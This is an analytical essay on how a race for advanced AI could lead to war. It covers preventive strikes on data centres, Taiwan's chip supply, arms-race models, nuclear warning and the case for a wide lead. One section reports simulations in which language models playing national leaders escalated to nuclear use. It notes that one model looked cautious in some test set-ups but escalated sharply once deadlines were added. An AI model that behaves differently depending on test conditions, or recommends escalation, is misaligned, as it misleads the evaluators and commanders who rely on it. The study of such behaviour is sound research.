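In a study for RAND, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash apply theories of preventive war to AI. They judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a preventive war is more likely if a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one than if it wants to stop a rival from getting AGI first. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

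Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder, quotes the four variables in RAND's framework:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the possibility that a stronger rival would make excessive demands.

The first three correspond to numbers in the two-period example. The fall from 0.6 to 0.1 is the shift in power, 0.6 is the chance that the attack succeeds, and 0.1 is the loss from fighting. The fourth depends on the rival's intentions. The United States would fear a large shift in power less if it expected a more powerful China to behave much as it does now.

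According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark explains that the danger is smaller if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because the country that is behind can hope to catch up.

The same two-period example can show why a country with AGI might be the more likely attacker. Suppose AGI gives a country a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, which will fall to 50 per cent when its rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 1.7 to that country, and waiting is worth at most 1.4. If a country without AGI has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which will fall to 10 per cent when its rival gets AGI, fighting now is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth up to 1.0. Both countries expect their chance of winning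 to fall by 40 percentage points, but only the one with AGI is strong enough to gain more by attacking than by waiting.

An essay by LawAI, a research institute, suggests that a country with AGI might use it to run millions of combat drones or break through its rivals' cyber defences, and might be tempted to attack before they could do the same. But the essay also notes that the victims might still have nuclear weapons. Unless the country with AGI could stop them from retaliating, or hide who had attacked them, it would have the same reasons for caution as before.

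RAND does not say how low a "low" probability is. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war would be low compared with the chance of peace, but governments would have good reason to reduce it. Still, the finding suggests that an AI race is much less likely to end in a deliberate preventive war than some predictions imply.

Clark sees an uncomfortable choice in the study, which is whether to warn governments that AI could transform the balance of power. A warning may make an attack more likely, because leaders who don't believe in AGI have no reason to start a war over it. But those leaders also have less reason to regulate AI or make agreements about it, and they might learn of the danger suddenly in a crisis, with no time to negotiate. Telling them early seems safer, especially if the warning covers the risks of attacking as well as those of falling behind.

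### What an attack over AI would require

Leaders would probably attack a rival's AI project only if they believed four things: that the project could give the rival a decisive advantage, that it was close enough to success to justify a war, that an attack would stop it, and that they could bear the retaliation. If each belief had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is invented, and the real chance could be higher, because a frightened government might persuade itself of the last two beliefs because it already held the first two.

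#### Belief in a decisive advantage

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's. The report adds that a country with AGI would still have to find ways to turn it into wealth and power, which may sometimes be unworkable.

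American advocates of racing give China reasons to change its mind. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and create an "eternal 1991". Chinese leaders study the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 as a warning, so they could easily read the phrase as a threat to their government.

#### Seeing it in time

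An attacker has to act before its rival finishes the AI, because a decisive advantage would by definition let the rival win any war. But the earlier it acts, the less evidence it has. A dangerous project might look like any other large data centre a year before an intelligence explosion, and by the time the danger is clear, perhaps a month into the explosion, it might be too late to attack. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's best AI were clearly undergoing such an explosion, which assumes that someone outside the project could tell.

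CNAS warns that there might be no single moment when outsiders could see AGI emerge. RAND's study of preventive action against AI programmes, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that uncertainty might frighten leaders into attacking, or discourage them from taking a great risk to prevent a danger whose size and timing they do not know. In 1964 uncertainty about China's bomb made American officials more cautious, but they did not think they could lose their country by waiting a few months.

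Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to ASI runs a significant risk of war unless its rivals don't understand how important ASI is, don't know about the project, or think they can still win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely because the project would be so large. Their argument is a strong reply to people who want to race because they believe ASI would give a decisive advantage, since a rival who shares that belief would have a reason to attack. But a government that wanted to stop an ASI project might find no workable way to do it.

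#### Destroying the project

Data centres are easy to damage because they are large buildings that depend on power lines and cooling equipment. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Stopping a national AI project is much harder, because engineers can store copies of a model's weights in many places and move the work to whatever computers survive.

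Suppose an attacker must destroy all of a rival's sites and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is 73 per cent for three sites, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for 20. Destroying only some of the sites might still delay the rival, because a leading model needs a great deal of computing power. But the attacker would be risking a nuclear war for what might be only a year's delay.

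RAND's researchers want to use this difficulty to discourage attacks. The study that Clark quotes recommends dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare capacity, so that no single strike could stop a project. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. A country that expected to survive its rival's success would have less reason to attack.

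Hardening data centres could also alarm a rival, which might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before construction was finished. The safest time to disperse data centres is therefore well before anybody is close to ASI. Defences for the country itself, such as better security for its power grid and command systems, should cause less alarm than defences for its ASI project alone.

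#### Expecting limited retaliation

Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. Neither side would want a full nuclear war, so the victim might hold back. They add that non-nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely by making it seem safer.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to prevent a change in the balance of power. Soviet missiles in Cuba were much easier to recognise as a threat than a computer program would be, and President Kennedy could show the world photographs of them.

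Kennedy blockaded Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey instead of launching the attack his military chiefs recommended. An air strike might have been far more dangerous than his advisers knew, because Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. The crisis shows that leaders will run a real risk of nuclear war over a shift in power, but may also look hard for alternatives to an attack. A government that feared a rival's AI could likewise begin with threats, sanctions or covert sabotage.

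Some American analysts want their government to study an attack anyway. CNAS recommends a planning exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes, who wrote its report, has said the options should include military strikes on Chinese data centres, although he acknowledges that these could lead to a general war. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that striking data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". Governments often study plans they never carry out, and an exercise might persuade officials that the attack would fail. China could still conclude from the public recommendation that it needs to protect its project or finish it sooner.

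### Taiwan and the supply of chips

China and the United States could go to war over Taiwan even if neither was willing to bomb the other's data centres. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, including those that Nvidia designs for American companies. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would add to existing tensions and could make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

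Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and the United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. Chinese leaders might therefore think that blockading Taiwan, which would cut off much of America's supply of chips, would be less risky than attacking the United States directly. But if the United States did fight, China would still be at war with a nuclear power.

American export controls may have made a war that destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan more tempting to China. When Chinese companies could freely buy chips made by TSMC, such a war would have hurt both countries' AI industries. China now gets fewer of its advanced chips from Taiwan, so it would have less to lose. It would still suffer badly from losing other Taiwanese chips and from the sanctions that would probably follow.

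A blockade of Taiwan would take time to affect an AI race. Suppose American companies have 300 units of computing power and add 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. China has 50 and adds 20 a year, two of them from Taiwan. The American advantage is 6 to 1. It would be about 4.6 to 1 after one year of blockade and 3.2 to 1 after three. The effect would be larger if the supply of chips were growing quickly, as it has been. But if Beijing thought the United States was only a few months from ASI, it would expect a blockade to come too late, because the Americans would already have the chips they needed.

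Capturing the factories would probably not help China much either. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and constant support from foreign suppliers, and the fighting could easily ruin them. Denying chips to the United States is a more plausible aim than gaining them for China.

Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and even without an AI race it could attack because of a Taiwanese declaration of independence or a change of leadership in Beijing. A race could still affect when it attacked. As long as Chinese leaders believe that their military position around Taiwan is improving, they have reason to wait. If they came to believe that American AI would soon give the United States a lasting advantage in the region, they would have the same reason to hurry that Moltke had in 1914. They could believe this without expecting superintelligence, because much less powerful AI could improve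 American drones and missile defences enough to make an invasion harder.

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan by moving some chip production home, and TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. Less dependence would weaken China's incentive to cut off the supply. It could also make Americans less willing to defend the island, which might encourage China to attack for reasons that predate the AI race.

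## War by misjudgement and escalation

Two countries can also end up in a war that neither government planned. Each arms because the other does, each misjudges the other's strength, and in a crisis one of them takes a step it would not have considered shortly before. The oldest formal theory of how this starts is a pair of equations describing arms buildups.

### Richardson's arms spiral

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, thought that countries arm partly by reflex. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write his equations as:

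d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

*x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, and the left side of each equation is how fast that level is changing. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. *g* and *h* represent hostility, which makes a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

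The build-up levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that restraint from cost outweighs mutual fear. Otherwise it never stops. For example, two identical countries might each spend $100 billion a year on arms, with *a* and *b* at 0.5 and hostility adding $10 billion a year.

| Reaction to the rival (*k* and *l*) | Each country's spending after ten years | Long-run spending |
|---|---|---|
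| 0.4 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.45 | $139 billion | $200 billion |
| 0.5 | $200 billion | Grows forever |
| 0.6 | $444 billion | Grows forever, and ever faster |

If fear (*k* and *l*) rises from 0.4 to 0.45, both countries eventually spend twice as much. If fear stays at 0.4 but restraint (*a* and *b*) falls from 0.5 to 0.4, their spending grows without limit. Cost may do less to restrain an AI race, because a data centre earns money from customers and a battleship does not.

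Faria and Martynyuk add a delay, since governments need time to gather intelligence, debate and build. If the delay is long enough, a country keeps arming after its rival has stopped, then cuts back too far, and the swings grow. For two identical countries, the longest safe delay is π / (2(*a* + *k*)), or about 21 months with the values in the top row of the table. If AI made both countries react and build ten times as fast, so that *a* was 5 and *k* was 4, the limit would fall to about two months, so countries that arm faster also need to learn about each other faster.

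Faria and Martynyuk overstate their result when they conclude that beyond this threshold "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". The equations describe arms, not fighting, and two countries could have wild swings in military spending without ever going to war.

Some theorists have argued that arms races can bring peace. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito's model of nuclear rivals implied that some arms races make war less likely and some kinds of disarmament make it more likely. *Arms Races and War Initiation* argues that these results depend on doubtful assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like. In most of the paper's alternative models, arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace.

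### What past arms races led to

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to settle the question with data on 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted smooth curves to each country's military spending and multiplied the two countries' growth rates before the dispute. The product is high only if both countries were arming quickly at the same time, which he counted as an arms race.

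| | Disputes that became wars | Disputes that did not | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| Without an arms race | 3 | 68 | 4% |

These figures are striking for political science, but critics soon found problems with them. Wallace counted pairs of countries, so he recorded each world war as several wars. Germany's wars with Russia, France and Britain in 1914 all grew out of one crisis, so they are not independent tests of a theory.

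In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated Wallace's analysis with different rules. He counted a mutual build-up only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before a dispute, and he coded the disputes differently. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no build-up before them. Diehl concluded that build-ups had no apparent relationship to whether disputes became wars.

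Diehl's 77 per cent figure shows that arms races are not necessary for war, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If build-ups came before only 15 of every 100 disputes and doubled the risk of war from 12.5 to 25 per cent, about three-quarters of the wars would still happen without a build-up, because most disputes would not involve one.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the link between arming and escalation using Diehl's measure and one by Michael Horn, which is based on whether countries were arming faster than they normally did. She found that arming made escalation more likely whichever measure or set of disputes she used. Leaving out the pairs of countries whose disputes were part of the world wars made little difference.

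All these studies begin with disputes, so they would miss an arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) dealt with this by first listing arms races between long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They counted an arms race when both countries increased their military spending or the size of their forces by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. They found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely.

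So arms races and war probably are correlated, although Wallace's 82 per cent exaggerates how strongly. That doesn't establish that arms races cause wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for research that could tell whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race might lead directly to war by giving one side a reason to attack before it falls behind. It might do so indirectly by worsening relations, so that a later crisis turns into war. Or countries might arm because they already expect to fight, in which case stopping the arms race would not stop the war. Germany and its neighbours rearmed in the 1930s largely because Hitler wanted conquests, and a treaty limiting tanks would not have changed that.

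The statistics are also hard to apply to AI. None of the wars in Wallace's or Diehl's data was between two countries that both had nuclear weapons. And companies do most of the spending on AI, so even an intense AI race might not show up in military budgets.

### When both sides expect to win

Two countries can miss a deal that would spare them a war because they disagree about who would win it.

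Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If both agree that the first country would win 60 per cent of the time, it expects 0.5 from fighting and its rival expects 0.3. Any split that gives each side at least that much will satisfy both. But if the first country puts its own chances at 70 per cent and its rival puts its own at 60 per cent, they will insist on 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than the whole prize. In general, no deal exists if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus their combined losses from fighting.

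This kind of optimism cannot explain an all-out nuclear war. If each side would lose 10 times what the disputed prize is worth, their estimated probabilities of winning would have to add up to more than 21 for both to prefer war, and they can't add up to more than 2. Nuclear powers are more likely to misjudge whether a small war would stay small, or whether the other side would back down before fighting started.

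Such mistakes are possible even when the weapons are easy to count. In February 2022, Russia seems to have expected to take Kyiv within days. Anyone could look up how many tanks each army had, but that did not reveal how well the Ukrainians would fight.

AI would make these judgements harder. Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides could each go to war believing they had a good chance of winning. They also point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. If both countries had secretly done this, each could be confident of its advantage without knowing how vulnerable it was.

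A country can parade a new missile to discourage an attack, but showing off a secret way into a rival's air-defence network is much harder, because the rival would then close it. A vague claim to have such a weapon would do little to convince the rival, since a government without one could say the same thing. The most valuable cyberweapons are therefore poor deterrents, and they give their owner a confidence that its rival does not share.

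Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. If he is right, better intelligence about a rival's AI could prevent a war even if it didn't slow the race.

### Less time to decide

A race would also speed up the automation of war. If one navy's missile defences take 20 seconds to react because an officer has to approve each shot, and its rival's take one second because no approval is needed, the first navy has a strong reason to stop requiring approval. Once neither navy requires it, they may have less control over what happens between their ships than either wanted.

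Stock markets have shown how quickly automated systems can trigger one another. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent, and the index regained most of the loss within half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in trading at a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall. Two armies have no shared authority that could pause a battle, although they could agree on some pauses in advance.

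Nuclear warning is the most serious case. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. He was right, as the satellite had detected sunlight on clouds. A machine programmed to treat the satellite's data as reliable would have passed the warning on.

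How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. The table assumes the warning system never misses an attack.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance the alarm is real, with a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000 | Chance the alarm is real, with a false alarm on 1 day in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

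In calm times, the first system's alarm is almost certainly false. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, and the same alarm would make them 99 per cent sure that missiles were coming. If the chance was really 1 in 10,000, they should be only 50 per cent sure. Fear and faulty sensors are much more dangerous together than separately, and leaders with six minutes to decide have little time to check the sensors or question their fears.

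Even if people formally make the decision, they may depend on AI to tell them what is happening. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders will trust AI too much in a crisis, when they are short of time and swamped with data. An enemy or a third party might also feed the AI false information. A general who can accept or reject its recommendation but cannot check it contributes little judgement of his own.

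### The fear of striking second

If a country thinks it could lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, it has a reason to use them early. Its own strike would then be pre-emptive, not preventive.

Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. Its loss is smaller when it strikes first because it destroys some of the missiles that would otherwise hit it. Striking first makes sense only if the country thinks there is more than an 80 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack. If AI finds enough of the rival's launchers to reduce the 80 to 40, striking first makes sense when that chance is above 40 per cent. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if a first strike would still be a catastrophe for the country that launched it.

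The rival can make the same calculation. It knows that the country now needs less provocation to attack, so it becomes more nervous, which gives the country more reason to expect an attack. Thomas Schelling, who analysed this problem in 1960, called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Sensible precautions can make this fear worse. A government protects its submarines by sending them to sea and its missile trucks by moving them out of their garages, but it would also do both before attacking.

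Secure nuclear forces largely remove this fear. If striking first would not reduce a country's losses, it is never better than waiting. Whether AI could defeat such forces is uncertain, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries could make states quick to attack. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

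### Crises played by language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves in a crisis by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model run all eight imaginary countries in each game. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions, including trade deals, disarmament, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten games with each of five models in each of three scenarios. They told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did not tell them that this was a simulation.

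The models generally built up their armed forces, even in a scenario that began peacefully. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in only 0.21 per cent of its actions in the peaceful scenario, but with eight countries each taking many actions over two weeks, that averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game. A raw version of GPT-4, without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for using nuclear weapons. It used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

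These models are now very old. Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence*. In each game, two models played nuclear-armed countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. There were 21 games and 329 turns in total.

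At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they never chose one.

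GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. When games had a deadline, it won 75 per cent of them, and its typical highest move rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

Payne's study also included accidents. A move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the player who made it knew that this was a mistake. Two of the tournament's three moves to all-out nuclear war were accidents of this kind. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". If each move carries a 10 per cent risk, ten nuclear moves have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one accident. A country can therefore take a series of risks that each seem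 acceptable and still probably cause an escalation it did not intend.

The 95 per cent figure is much less informative. Under Payne's rules, the side that escalates further gains territory, a large enough gain wins the game, and players lose no points for deaths. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. A model that used nuclear weapons may simply have worked out how to win. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

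Other tests suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put single questions to eight models instead of having them play a game. In questions about a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. No model chose to use them more than 1.9 per cent of the time. The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times with the options reordered, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

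In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the question and found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In that game only one country had nuclear weapons, and launching them was always the winning move, so a high rate of launches is weak evidence of what a model would do against an enemy that could fire back. The difference between languages is still a concern, because a general would not expect an adviser's views on nuclear war to depend on the language of the briefing.

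All of this is weak evidence about governments. A president has a family and voters, has advisers who may refuse to obey, and knows that a nuclear war would be real. Leaders have also made concessions, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey in 1962, whereas Payne's models never made one. A study by Max Lamparth and others, which Payne cites, found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

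The experiments are better evidence about AI as an adviser. An officer who asked a model once might get a confident, well-argued recommendation, with no sign that asking again would have produced a different one. Armies can reduce this problem by asking repeatedly, in different words, and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. They would have to do this before a crisis, since they may not have time during one.

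### Promises to keep people in charge

Most nuclear powers have promised not to let AI decide when to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that people would keep control, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made such a commitment in some form.

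These promises are useful because officials who oppose automation can cite them, but no other country can check whether they are kept. Inspectors could see people at the controls of a missile base, but software might still be able to send a launch order without them. The promises also cover mainly the final decision. A country could keep its word and still let AI judge whether an attack had begun, choose the targets and draw up the options for its president. The unwritten agreement on military AI from the Shenzhen summit covers more than nuclear weapons.

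Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge, and mention a Soviet system known as the "dead hand". If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would allow retaliation without an order from Moscow. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to launch the missiles, so it was not fully automatic. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Payne gives another reason a state might automate, citing experiments which suggest that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

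However, the dead hand also gave Soviet leaders who knew about it less reason to launch at the first alarm, because their country would retaliate even if they were dead. Automation that guarantees retaliation may give leaders more time to think, while automation that speeds up the first launch takes time away. A promise that only requires a person to be involved does not distinguish between the two.

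### How AI could make crises safer

AI could also prevent some of these mistakes. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it might be less prone than people to emotion and faulty reasoning, and that it could help countries monitor arms-control agreements. Sarah Kreps expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. This is one reason she argues for quickly ending the uncertain period before AGI arrives. A system that compared thousands of satellite images a day might have dispelled the belief in a missile gap within weeks.

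Better warning could help most. In the table above, the second system gives a false alarm a hundred times less often than the first. Over a 13-day crisis, that cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 77,000. But leaders will rightly trust the better system more, and may be less likely to question it when it is wrong. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew that the Soviet system was new and unreliable. Still, the large drop in false alarms should usually matter more than the slight increase in trust, as long as the system works as well in a real crisis as it did in tests.

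Nobody can be sure of that, since there has never been a nuclear war from which an AI could learn. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's argument that an AI which assumed its opponent was perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An AI that reads radar extremely well could still be poor at guessing why a frightened leader has moved his missiles.

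The benefits also depend on who has the technology. If only one side can tell a false alarm from a real attack, the other can still start a war by mistake, so each country benefits from its rival having a good warning system. The United States and Russia acted on this in 2000, when they agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches. They argued about taxes and legal liability, relations got worse, and the centre never opened.

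## Whether a wide lead is safer than a close race

A country far ahead in an AI race has time to stop and test its AI, but its rival has more reason to attack before the lead becomes permanent. In a close race, each side can still hope to win without a war, but neither has much time for safety. Katzke and Futerman say that a racing state can avoid provoking an attack if its rivals believe they might win the race. However, the race would have to be close enough that the state could lose it.

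### How the dangers change with the lead

Some invented numbers show how these dangers might balance. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 40 per cent if the leader has no time to spend on safety, and halves for every six months it spends. The chance of an attack by the rival rises by 1 percentage point for each month of the lead. The table gives the chance of at least one of these disasters.

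| Lead | Leader spends all of it on safety | Leader spends half | Leader spends none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 months | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 12 months | 21% | 30% | 47% |
| 18 months | 22% | 30% | 51% |
| 24 months | 26% | 32% | 54% |

If the leader spends all its spare time on safety, the safest lead is about a year. A longer lead gives the rival more reason to attack and adds little safety. A leader that uses none of its lead for safety is worse off than a country with no lead, because it alarms its rival without gaining any safety.

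With other numbers, the safest lead could be two months or five years. The example also assumes that the rival reacts to the full lead even while the leader is slowing down and using it up. A rival that could see the slowdown might feel less need to attack. A close race can also become very unequal within weeks if AI starts to speed up its own development, so being close removes the reason to attack only while progress is fairly gradual.

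Both countries could also agree to slow down together. The table compares this with the two kinds of race.

| | Wide lead | Close race | Joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carelessness** | Low if the leader uses its spare time | High, because testing could cost a country the race | Low while both keep the agreement |
| **Attack** | Most likely if the lead looks permanent | Less likely while both think they could win | Unlikely unless one side suspects cheating |
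| **Loss of control** | Less likely if the lead is long enough to solve alignment | Most likely | Least likely if researchers use the extra time well |
| **Concentrated power** | Greatest, because nobody can match the leader | Smaller, because rivals limit one another | Depends on who runs the agreement |

A joint slowdown looks best for most of these dangers, but it is the hardest option to arrange, and it could end in a faster race than before. During a five-year pause, both countries might keep buying chips for ordinary AI. If one then broke the agreement, it could immediately train much larger models than anyone could have before the pause. Limiting chips as well as training would reduce this danger.

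In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a narrower kind of cooperation, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that let outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets. The cartel would make promises of restraint easier to check, though it would not slow AI down by itself. It would also give its members a great deal of power over everyone else's AI.

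### The case for a commanding lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a wide American lead in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He claims that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Dictators could use it to conquer the world and control their own people completely, and rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation. He thinks China could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously, at least unless American AI companies greatly improved their security, so the United States can't count on staying ahead without effort.

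Aschenbrenner argues that a wide lead would make AI safer. In a tight race, he says, each side would rush through the intelligence explosion without caution, for fear that the other would get superintelligence first. Only a "healthy lead" would leave the "margin of error" to get through that period, so in his view a narrow American victory would not be enough.

Much of this agrees with the safety-cutting models described earlier, in which a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. But the leader in those models knows exactly how far ahead it is and gains nothing by going faster. A real leader might want profits, medical cures or military power sooner, and might not know how much time its lead gives it.

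The United States had a wide lead between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had an atomic bomb, and it misjudged how long the lead would last. On 20 September 1949, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. If the Americans had been counting on three more years to make a dangerous technology safe, they would have found out too late that their lead was already over.

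A leader can also use each month of its lead only once. If a country is 12 months ahead and pauses for nine, it is then only three months ahead. That may not matter if one long pause solves alignment for good. But if each of the next six generations of AI needs new safety work, a 12-month lead allows an average of two months for each.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which ties its willingness to pause to having a significant lead, suggests that Aschenbrenner is partly right. A lead does make caution easier. But a company's stated policy is weak evidence of what a government would do, especially one that had told its voters for years that it had to win.

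### A deal offered from strength

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests how a wide lead might become less provocative. He wanted a coalition of democracies to have military superiority and deny rivals advanced chips, but share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that even hostile states would eventually prefer those benefits to fighting a stronger opponent. The "eternal 1991" that Katzke and Futerman quote was his most optimistic outcome. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for companies and governments to pace AI development together.

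Aschenbrenner suggested a similar bargain. Once it was clear that China could not win, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

A generous offer from the leader would give the laggard less reason to attack, but the laggard would have to trust the leader to keep its word once it no longer needed to. The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan. An international agency would have taken control of all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs, but only after the inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and went on building its own bomb. Stalin might have refused any plan, but this one asked him to stop while the Americans still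 had their bombs, and they would always know how to make more.

### Why a rival might not accept the lead

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could provoke an attack. This applies especially to a commanding US lead, which would leave Chinese leaders to choose between military action and "permanent subordination to US power". The quotation is from *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their paper.

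Katzke and Futerman point out that an attack would only have to remove the American lead, not end the American project. Suppose the United States is 12 months from ASI, China is 24 months away, and progress is proportional to computing power. If China destroyed half of America's computing power, the United States would also need 24 months. This would be much easier than destroying every American data centre. But China would have to expect the United States to strike Chinese data centres in return, which could restore the American lead.

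The United States might try to hide its project, but according to AI Frontiers this probably wouldn't work, because rivals could monitor energy use and track well-known researchers.

Theft would shrink the lead, so Aschenbrenner wants much better security at AI companies. But theft is also the least violent way for a laggard to catch up. CNAS (2026) advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and Chinese officials presumably have similar ideas. Making theft impossible would prolong the leader's advantage but leave its rival with fewer alternatives to an attack.

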